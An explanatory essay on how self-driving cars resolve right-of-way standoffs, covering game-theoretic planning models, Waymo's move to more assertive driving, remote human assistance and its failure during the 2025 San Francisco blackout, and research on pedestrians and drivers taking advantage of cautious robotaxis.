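1. It identifies what both sides can see, such as who is moving and who has stopped. Anything only one of them knows has to be left out, because the other cannot reason from it.
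2. It lists the joint plans, which here are "the car goes first" and "the human goes first".
3. It asks which plan the two would settle on if they could discuss it. If the human is still rolling and the car is stationary, they would probably let her go, because she would lose more time by stopping than the car loses by waiting.
4. It checks that the answer would be equally obvious to her. If so, the car waits without hesitating, and it pulls away as soon as she has cleared the junction.

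*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) supports the theory with an experiment on signals. Two players see three boxes. Each box hides either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them points. Only one player, the sender, knows what is in each box. She can place one token on one box, and the other player, the receiver, then decides which boxes to open.

When there is one banana and two scorpions, senders put the token on the banana. When there are two bananas and one scorpion, they typically put it on the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. The token now means "avoid" instead of "open", although the experimenters paired players at random each round and the players had no chance to agree on a code. Marking the scorpion is what they would have agreed to do, because it wins two bananas instead of one.

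Two other results also fit the theory. Senders reverse the signal much less often if the receiver doesn't know how many bananas there are, and they usually go back to marking a banana if both know that the receiver may open only one box. Similarly, a driver who sees flashing headlights has to work out which message would make sense to both people in that situation.

Virtual bargaining differs from predicting the other driver and responding to her. Prediction is circular, because her next move depends on what she expects the car to do, which depends on what she thinks it expects of her, and so on. In the game above, the car should wait whenever it puts the chance of her going above 0.6%, and she should apply the same rule to the car. A careful prediction of a driver at a junction will rarely put that chance below 0.6%, so both can end up waiting even when each predicts the other quite accurately.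 Virtual bargaining avoids the circle because both sides work out what the two of them would agree to do if they could negotiate.

But it works only when the answer is obvious. The bananas are an easy case because both players want the same thing, whereas two drivers who arrive together each want to go first. Chater says simulating a bargain between people with conflicting interests needs a better theory of bargaining than game theory has produced. Even haggling over a single item becomes difficult when neither side knows what it is worth to the other. The car likewise cannot tell whether the driver opposite is late for a hospital appointment or in no hurry.

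Negotiation can also fail when the car and the human driver know different things. Suppose the car's sensors detect a cyclist whom a parked van hides from the driver. The car waits for the cyclist, but the driver thinks it is waiting for her. They reach different bargains because the car has better information than she does. People can assume that other people see and think much as they do, while engineers would have to build or train that similarity into a car.

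Chater thought in 2023 that a truly social robot was still very far off, partly because of the failings of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. That part of his argument is now badly out of date, but better models do not solve the problem of the hidden cyclist. A self-driving car also needs much less than general social intelligence, because road users have only a few actions and signals to choose from. Chater and colleagues make this point when they call driving an approachable special case. Their 2019 paper is a proposal without a road test, and it is not yet known whether the theory can settle real encounters in a second or two.

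### Planning around the human's reaction

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues describe a car that plans its movements by considering how a human driver will react to them. They later wrote, in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), that treating human-driven cars as moving obstacles is physically safe but makes a self-driving car defensive and hard for other drivers to understand.

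In simplified form, the car chooses its actions u_R to maximise

R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x is the current position and speed of both cars, and R_R is a score for how well things go for the self-driving car, including safety and progress. The important term is u_H*(u_R), the human's best response to what the car does. To find it, the planner needs a second score, R_H, for how well things go for the human. The planner predicts the human's response to each move the car could make, then picks the move that gives the best result when combined with that response.

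In a lane change, a planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle waits and merges behind her. A planner that accounts for her reaction can merge in front, because it predicts that she will brake a little. Some of the resulting behaviour looks like communication. At a junction, for example, the car backs up slightly to get the human to go first. This move came from the planner's calculation of how reversing would affect the human's behaviour; Sadigh and colleagues did not program it as a signal. Their user study suggested that such moves changed people's driving in the intended way.

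People don't always choose the best response, so Sadigh and colleagues model them as "noisily optimal". The probability of an action is proportional to exp(R_H), so one more point of reward makes an action about 2.7 times as likely, and five more points make it about 150 times as likely. Mistakes that lose more reward are less likely, but the model never rules them out.

In the right-of-way game, this planner has an advantage over the human driver. It calculates that if the car goes, her best response is to wait and lose 3 rather than crash and lose 1,000. If the car waits, she goes and the car loses 3. The planner therefore has the car go first, and would do so in every such encounter.

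The plan relies on her noticing. If she fails to yield with probability q, going costs the car 1,000q on average, compared with 3 for letting her go. Going is worthwhile only if q is below 0.3%, and plenty of drivers look at their phones more often than that. In related work, Sadigh and colleagues gave the car some credit for finding out more about the human, with a score of roughly this form:

(uncertainty before the move − uncertainty after it) + λ × (progress towards the goal)

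The weight λ (lambda) sets how much progress counts. A car planning this way may inch forward partly to see whether the other driver reacts. If she brakes, she has probably seen the car. If she keeps the same speed, the car should stop while it can still do so easily.

### Social value orientation

A planner that always goes first because people will always brake is efficient for its passengers and unpleasant for everyone else. Engineers can make it more considerate by counting the other driver's losses as well. Schwarting and colleagues borrowed a way of doing so from social psychology in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019). They describe each driver by an angle φ (phi), called her social value orientation, and calculate her utility as

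cos φ × (own outcome) + sin φ × (other's outcome)

At 0° she cares only about herself. At 45° she gives both outcomes equal weight, and at 90° she cares only about the other person.

Suppose that going first would save the self-driving car 2 seconds and delay the other driver by 5. Going is then worth 2 cos φ − 5 sin φ compared with yielding. This is negative once tan φ exceeds 2/5, so the car yields at any angle above about 21.8°. The car doesn't have to be especially generous to yield here, because the other driver has much more at stake.

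The same formula can describe people. A self-driving car can watch how another driver behaves, estimate her angle, and use it to predict whether she will make room. Schwarting and colleagues found that this reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%. This is useful, but it doesn't show that people find the resulting driving considerate. A car with a low angle could also use the estimate to pick out generous drivers and pull in front of them.

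Considerate drivers still need a convention for who goes first. In the right-of-way game, going first saves one side 3 seconds and delays the other by 3, so a driver at exactly 45°, who weighs both sides' time equally, has no preference about who goes. Above 45°, each driver would rather let the other go first, so two very polite drivers have as much trouble settling the order as two selfish ones.

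### From inching forward to "confidently assertive"

In a 2009 test, one of Google's self-driving cars got stuck at a four-way stop, according to ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* The car was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept rolling forward a little, as people do.

By 2014, Google's cars inched forward at junctions when their turn came, so that others would not try to go first. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team fixing problems found in road tests, said the cars needed to be assertive without being aggressive, because otherwise "everybody will just stomp on you all day" (Johnson, 2014, *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*). On motorways, the cars also followed other vehicles more closely than some driving manuals recommend, to discourage people from pulling into the gap.

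Inching forward did not always work. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes a video that Brown analysed, in which a Google car creeps into a four-way stop so timidly that the other driver doesn't notice. IBTimes UK reported another encounter from Google's early testing, in which a cyclist reached a four-way stop about a second before the car. He was balancing on his bike, and each small movement to stay upright could look like the start of a crossing. The car hesitated, and they were stuck for about two minutes. Other cyclists would probably have recognised what he was doing at once.

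Google's project became Waymo, whose cars acquired a reputation for politeness. The reporter Katherine Bindley says in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that in a tie at a four-way stop, a Waymo would always let the other driver go first. Human drivers could therefore rely on the Waymo to yield, much like the convention that supporters of caution expect people to learn.

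Waymo then moved away from it. In *Introducing Drivership* (February 2025), the company made society's expectations, including courtesy, its test of good driving. Reports of more assertive cars followed within months. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) relayed findings from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose reporter had ridden with the engineering professor William Riggs. The cars now began rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, as many human drivers do.

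David Margines, a product manager at Waymo, told the Chronicle that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because she does what others expect. He said the company had expected a trade-off between strictly obeying traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in reasonable time, but "it wasn't that at all." His explanation is plausible, since a driver who takes her turn promptly leaves others less to guess. But SFist had not seen the data behind Waymo's claim that the changes made its cars safer.

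*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report from December, gives the fullest account. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Bindley reports that at a wide four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. Human drivers often use a neighbouring car as a shield in this way, which is a fairly sophisticated form of negotiation.

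She also lists an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers and a lane change without a signal. These were mistakes or rule-breaking, and neither helped settle who went first. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road. A car can take its turn promptly at a four-way stop without breaking any of them.

People disagree about the result. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown but now finds that they drive at least as well as an Uber driver. In mid-2026, a Los Angeles Times columnist described her Waymo pushing into bumper-to-bumper traffic in Venice Beach to turn left, annoying the drivers around it, and called this "a real jerk move". But if the car had waited for a proper gap at rush hour, it might have been there for a long time, with other cars stuck behind it.

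These reports are good evidence that Waymo changed its cars on purpose. They don't show how many standoffs remain, because they include no counts from before and after the change.

### When influence becomes pressure

A car that can influence people can also push them around. Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 planner sometimes blocked two lanes to make a human driver move into a third. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated car that first tests how fast the driver behind it wants to travel. If she wants to go faster than a set limit, 23 m/s (about 83 km/h) in the example, the car slows down in front of her until she changes lanes. The planner steers her towards the widest gap, so the manoeuvre may well help her, but she might not see it as help when a self-driving car brakes in front of her on a motorway.

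Chater's account of social interaction helps explain what is wrong with this. He distinguishes interacting with someone, which requires a shared plan, from acting upon them. His example of the latter is helping a colleague at a conference by picking her up and carrying her to the registration desk. She gets where she wanted to go, but nobody asked her. A car that blocks a driver until she changes lanes is closer to acting upon her than to negotiating with her.

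Pedestrians have more reason to worry, because they have much more to lose in a collision than the people in the car. A planner that relies on others to avoid a crash can therefore rely on pedestrians most. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo surprised him by starting to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. The car may have calculated correctly that he was out of danger, but he had no way to check.

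Supporters of negotiation can reply that every car on the road influences people, even a cautious one, whether or not its designers take this into account. A car that waits at a junction delays the drivers behind it and may tempt one of them to overtake. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) accept that aggressive robot cars would change how people drive, so they propose building courtesy into the planner. They found that courtesy also helps to explain recorded human driving, and they suggest that future cars could be more courteous than people are now.

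This reply is good in principle, but designers still have to distinguish an acceptable nudge from pressure. A safety envelope can help by checking, before the car moves, that it could still stop if the human did not react as predicted. Inching forward at a four-way stop passes this test. Pulling out at full speed, confident that another driver will brake, fails it and also breaks the RSS rule that right of way is given, not taken.

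However, blocking a lane can pass the same test, since it need not put anyone in danger. In that case, designers have to limit how much delay and annoyance the car may cause for its own benefit, which is roughly what the angle φ controls. At present, the company whose passengers are in the car would choose that angle. It probably hears about slow trips from its passengers more often than it hears from the drivers who had to brake.

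## Ask a remote human for help

If caution and negotiation have failed, a self-driving car can send its camera images to a person elsewhere and ask for advice. A person looking at the balancing cyclist who held up Google's early car would probably have understood the scene within seconds.

There is a good case for making a remote human the social fallback. If the cars drive well, few encounters will end in a standoff, so a small staff could look after a large fleet. People also have a lifetime's practice in reading other people, and can usually see that a pedestrian at the kerb is on the phone and doesn't intend to cross. A car that has already stopped can often wait another ten seconds without endangering anyone.

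Chater and colleagues doubted that a car could tell which encounters to hand to a human, but a standoff is easier to recognise than most difficulties because a timer can detect it. If the car has had priority for ten seconds and nobody has moved, it needs help, whatever the reason.

### What the helper sees and decides

In early 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other American companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Waymo's letter gives the most detail about what happens when a car meets something ambiguous:

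1. The car sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed on its own, as an extra check.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right certificate for that kind of question. Agents don't watch particular cars, and they return to a common pool after each answer.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle.
4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held off following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride across it.

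Waymo says its remote agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car stays in control of its own driving while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent replies.

Other companies divide the work a little differently. Zoox's helpers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned next move. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the helper can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's helpers can approve a manoeuvre that goes beyond the car's pre-approved behaviour. The helper then decides what is acceptable on the road, the kind of judgement that a safety envelope leaves out.

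A helper can also deal with the aftermath of a crash. When a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Unlike a remote assistant, who only advises the car, a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates while watching a screen, so a delayed picture can cause a crash. A remote assistant's advice can also be out of date, but the car still monitors the road as it follows the advice. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but in February 2026 it said it had never used the tool outside training.

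Remote helpers sometimes misread a scene. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a question about whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB reports that the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Other drivers at the scene also passed the bus, for a total of six vehicles.

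All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), argues that the school bus incident casts doubt on this. The car had asked because it was unsure about the signals, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. A car can check fairly well whether a suggested path is clear. Checking advice about a rule or another driver's intentions is much harder, and in a standoff the car needs advice about intentions.

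### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. The utility, PG&E, said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

Traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the company reported three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

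This worked for the first few hours. In its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. The company had already begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment, and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

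Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. Together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, by the commission's definition. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo added that some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, not at dark signals. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, and the broadcaster KQED, in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stops for cars.

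In its *Reply Comments* (2026), the city's transport agency, SFMTA, identified 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters had to move a third that was in their way at the burning substation. Stationary Waymos also blocked public transport in seven of the incidents, holding up one vehicle for 41 minutes.

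Calling the company did not help much. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

SFMTA's account is one party's filing in a regulatory dispute, and the agency concedes that it cannot tell from its records how much of the harm came from the cars and how much from the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and the large majority were unrelated to self-driving cars. But the delayed ambulance and the blocked fire crew are specific incidents with times and places, and they are strong evidence that waiting for an answer isn't always safe, even for a car that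 has stopped gently.

### How the backlog grows

A remote team can cope for hours and then fall behind within minutes. Suppose a company has 1,200 cars on the road and 20 helpers, and each request takes 30 seconds. The helpers can handle 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour at a random time, so the team gets 20 requests a minute and, on average, half the helpers are free.

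When the lights go out, each car requests help once every 20 minutes, so the fleet sends 60 requests a minute, 20 more than the staff can answer. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting. Even if no more requests arrive, the last car waits another five minutes while the staff answer the others. If the requests continue for another ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting and the last one waits ten minutes for an answer.

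The company planned for cars to need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once for the same reason. Requests then back up even though the helpers work as fast as usual and no car asks unreasonably often. Human drivers also struggle at dark traffic signals, but they decide for themselves when to go instead of all waiting for the same 20 helpers.

A car that is already waiting for help doesn't send new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. But a stationary car can block the ones behind it, and those may then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who commented on the blackout for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that Waymo may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if its system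 treats each car separately.

The order of the queue also matters. In the example, a car blocking an ambulance could be 200th in line. If the helpers dealt with that car first, it would get an answer in about half a minute, with no additional staff.

### What Waymo changed, and what its critics wanted

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It began giving its cars information about power outages so that they would cross junctions with unpowered traffic signals more decisively. By the end of January it had also set up alerts for surges in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out.

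Marking a region is a sensible fix because one person's decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. But it depends on somebody at the company recognising what has happened. A blackout is easy to identify, but after an earthquake the cars could meet blocked streets, dark signals and people directing traffic by hand in the same evening.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many requests at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he said that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an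 earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, both wanted extra permit requirements for large fleets.

Smith says that if a car pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system still relies on a person to take over when it cannot cope. He also suggests several possible causes of the jam, including a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He says this is speculation, but Waymo's later account of a backlog is consistent with it.

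I would put the design problem slightly differently.

The letters to Senator Markey mostly describe how a vehicle pulls over or stops safely when it loses its connection. But Waymo said that in San Francisco the connection worked and the agents were busy. Slow answers left some cars standing at the junction.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission both said after the blackout that they were looking into it. The public evidence from early 2026 comes largely from Waymo's answers and the city's reply, not from a regulator's findings. At a hearing held by San Francisco's supervisors on 2 March, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or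 when it would have more capacity.

KQED reported that a state law passed in 2024 gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds. Such a line would have spared the dispatcher most of her 53 minutes, but the rule covers calls from emergency crews, not requests from cars.

### What companies disclosed about their staff

The following information comes from the letters and Senator Markey's follow-up questions in early 2026. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and helper.

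| Company | Where remote staff work | Remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No; 2 mph tool, unused on the road | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
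| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Texas, Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats these delays as a serious risk and criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines. The delays would matter a great deal for remote driving, but for a car waiting at a junction, the extra tenth of a second from using staff abroad is trivial compared with the minutes it might spend in a queue. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the supervisors that the location of the staff "had no implications" for the blackout, and he is probably right about the delay. That leaves open whether helpers abroad know American road rules and customs well enough. Waymo trains them on local rules but doesn't require a US driving licence.

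In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says it has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but none of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles request help. Waymo calls its own figure a trade secret.

Without that figure, outsiders cannot check the claim that hard encounters are rare. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents working nonstop could answer about 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so the agents could answer roughly one request every three miles. The true rate is presumably far lower, and Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen over time. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these are shares of the total, so they don't show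 whether the number of requests fell.

Zoox describes the most relevant precaution. It monitors how busy its helpers are and, when they are overstretched, can add staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. In the invented example, a company that responded this way in the first few minutes could keep the queue short, provided it could get its cars off the road without asking the same helpers.

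### Which encounters can wait for an answer

Remote help suits situations where a single car is stuck for an unusual reason and isn't blocking anyone who urgently needs to pass. For example, a delivery van may have stopped across a narrow street, with its driver gesturing at the car to go round. A remote helper can understand the gesture and suggest a path, and a ten-second delay makes little difference to anyone.

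Remote help doesn't suit the ordinary encounter at the four-way stop. Suppose the human driver rolls forward at 3 m/s and a helper takes four seconds to look at the scene and answer. By then the driver has travelled 12 metres and is probably across the junction. If she stopped instead, the advice to let her go first is out of date, and following it could start the standoff the helper was supposed to prevent. Waymo says it doesn't design its requests for help to avoid collisions in real time. Most negotiation between road users is also over too quickly for a remote helper to join in.

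A helper is more useful once a standoff has lasted long enough that both sides are sure something is wrong. Even then, the helper can influence the other driver mainly through the car's movements. Some cars have an outside speaker, which San Francisco's firefighters use to reach the company when a car doesn't respond to their hand signals. A helper could perhaps use it to tell a family at the kerb to go ahead, which would be faster than inching the car forward, but a driver with closed windows would be less likely to hear it.

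Companies can make long waits less common by hiring more helpers, answering urgent requests first and taking cars off the road sooner, but a large enough surge in requests can still overwhelm any number of staff. The car therefore needs a limit on how long it waits for an answer, and something safe to do when the time runs out.

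## Change the road, the signals or the enforcement

Caution, negotiation and remote help are all ways to improve what the car does. Some critics think this can never be enough, because people learn how a car behaves and then act differently around it.

Suppose a company's cars always give way when in doubt, and some local drivers start pulling out in front of them. The company responds by making the cars inch forward at junctions, as though they were about to go. This works on drivers who don't know the cars well. But the cars will still brake if the other driver keeps coming, because no company can let its cars hit people to deter other drivers. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, compares this to poker in *Some places have driving so chaotic that robots face a challenge*: "you can't play poker when everybody knows you are bluffing." Once drivers have learned that the cars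 will brake, they can ignore the inching.

Human drivers can bluff because other people can't be sure they will stop. A self-driving car loses this advantage as it becomes more reliable at stopping, and a remote helper cannot restore it. If the critics are right, somebody has to change what other people know about the car, where they can go, or the penalty for pushing in front of it.

### The crossing game

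*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to make this argument about crosswalks. A pedestrian can cross now, wait, or take another route, and a driver can yield or keep going. Their interaction is a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian and the driver each want the other to give way, but would rather give way than collide.

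Local habits affect whether pedestrians step out in front of cars, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. Drivers are more likely to yield where traffic is already slow or tourists wander into the road. Where pedestrians always wait, stepping out is riskier, which gives them another reason to wait.

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, observes that on most streets pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way. Most drivers would stop for a pedestrian they saw in the road, but pedestrians have far more to lose and cannot rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. A self-driving car will not be drunk or distracted, and pedestrians know that it will follow the law. Millard-Ball concludes that they could cross whenever they liked, as long as the car had room to brake. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians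 may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him describing the passenger's experience as "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

### How small a risk keeps a pedestrian waiting

Suppose a woman wants to cross at a crosswalk without signals, and an approaching car still has room to stop. If she waits for a gap, she loses 10 seconds. If she steps out and the car stops, she loses nothing and the car loses 5 seconds. If the car fails to stop, it injures her badly, which we treat as a loss of 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. (All these numbers are invented.)

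Let r be the chance that the car fails to stop. Stepping out then costs her 10,000,000 × r seconds on average. She has no reason to prefer either choice when this equals the cost of waiting:

10,000,000 × r = 10, so r = 1 in 1,000,000

| Chance that the car fails to stop | Average loss from stepping out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 seconds | Wait |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 seconds | Wait |
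| 1 in 1 million | 10 seconds | Either |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 second | Step out |
| Zero | 0 seconds | Step out |

A driver who fails to stop once in 100,000 times is very careful, but the expected harm of stepping out in front of that driver is still ten times the harm of waiting. This is why a small risk is enough to keep people on the kerb.

If cars always stopped for anyone in the road, two outcomes would be stable in the same sense as at the four-way stop: either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or she waits and the car goes. When the risk is above one in a million, only the second is stable, because she would rather wait even though nearly every driver would stop. When the risk is lower, she can get the outcome she prefers by stepping off the kerb first, but the car cannot make her wait by driving on, because she knows it will brake.

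Real pedestrians would not all change their behaviour at the same level of risk. Someone who expects to wait a minute for a gap should step out at any risk below about 1 in 170,000, while a parent with a pushchair may never step out. So we should expect behaviour to change gradually as people gain confidence in the cars.

There are also limits to how far pedestrians can take advantage of self-driving cars. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car will hit her unless it can swerve. She also has to know that the car drives itself. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that people who cannot tell may keep waiting. This uncertainty protects today's robotaxis less, since many have conspicuous sensors on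 the roof.

Short delays to a robotaxi can add up. One of Templeton's readers asks why any of this matters, since a robotaxi that lets someone push in at a four-way stop loses only about 3 seconds. That is a fair question about a single encounter, but people may step out repeatedly along a street. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 2 km in four minutes. If somebody steps out every 200 metres and each stop adds 8 seconds, the trip takes a third longer for the car and everyone stuck behind it.

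### Do people take advantage of self-driving cars?

The best evidence from real streets concerns drivers who cut in. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a dataset of recordings from Waymo's cars, published in 2021, to compare 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of the Waymo with 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of a human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of the human-driven cars. At 50 km/h, a car covers 7.6 metres in about half a second. The gap was still smaller in front of the Waymo when the comparison included only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

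This fits the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Drivers who are sure that the car behind will brake have the least reason to avoid short gaps, yet gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the Waymos (9% against 14%). The paper also reports contradictory figures for relative speed. In one place, drivers who cut in were typically 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, and in another the Waymo was at least as fast in 91% of cases. If the first figure is right, many of these drivers were pulling away from the Waymo and needed less room. The recordings also date from before Waymo made its cars more assertive.

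A simulator allows a cleaner comparison. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, studied 50 drivers from New York City who met a self-driving car at a virtual four-way junction with yield signs. The car adjusted its speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of it always yielded, another never did, and a third imitated human drivers. Adding up the paper's counts gives these results:

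| Version of the car | Human went first when the human had priority | Human went first when the car had priority |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 61 of 75 (81%) | 54 of 75 (72%) |
| Imitates human drivers | 52 of 75 (69%) | 34 of 75 (45%) |
| Never yields | 4 of 74 (5%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |

The always-yielding car lost its turn far more often than the one that imitated people. But it had offered its turn by stopping, so drivers who accepted weren't exploiting it. Drivers still let it go first in more than a quarter of the encounters where it had priority. Each driver met each version only about four times, so they had little chance to learn which one they were dealing with.

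On a real street, a car that never yielded would endanger the few drivers who didn't give way to it. The design might still appeal to a designer, because the car nearly always went first in the simulator, where nobody could get hurt.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, asked 27 people to cross the path of a real vehicle 20 times each. When the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to meet, the vehicle either kept going or yielded by slowing to half speed, with probabilities taken from a game of chicken played over many short turns. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to walk in tiny steps. A person on board could cut the power at any time.

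The pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, as the model predicts. The model fitted best when it treated a collision as no worse for them than a 3-second delay, whereas Soni and Fox would expect the equivalent of millions of seconds in real traffic. The 3-second figure is probably so low because the vehicle was slow and a person was ready to stop it. It may also include the discomfort of a near miss.

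The person on board made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. All three pedestrians said they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without the emergency stop. Three is a small number, but these pedestrians did what Millard-Ball predicts, for the reason he gives.

Surveys disagree on whether people say they would take more risks around self-driving cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2022 Australian survey in which 493 people reported a greater intention to cross in front of self-driving cars than human-driven ones in risky situations. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) found no significant difference among 223 pedestrians and cyclists in Wuhan, a Chinese city with commercial robotaxis. The 194 drivers in its 2023 survey said they would be slightly less aggressive towards self-driving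 cars. However, the paper's score leaves out everyone who called an aggressive move unlikely or only slightly likely, so it doesn't show how many people would try one.

He and colleagues also had observers ride in Wuhan's driverless taxis for two weeks. The observers recorded 367 cases of emergency braking, some for pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles rushing past. The study has no matching count for human-driven taxis, which may brake for the same people just as often.

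Earlier research on pedestrians is also mixed. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites one study from 2020 in which pedestrians expected fully automated cars to always stop for them, and another from the same year that found no discernible difference in pedestrians' behavior.

The anecdotes are also inconsistent. In a 2018 article in Semiconductor Engineering, the psychologist Peter Hancock said that "you can bully self-driving cars" by edging towards them, because they will move away. Bryan Salesky, whose company Argo AI was testing cars with Ford, said he had seen no unusual reactions from the public. His cars had two people inside, so passers-by may have taken them for ordinary cars.

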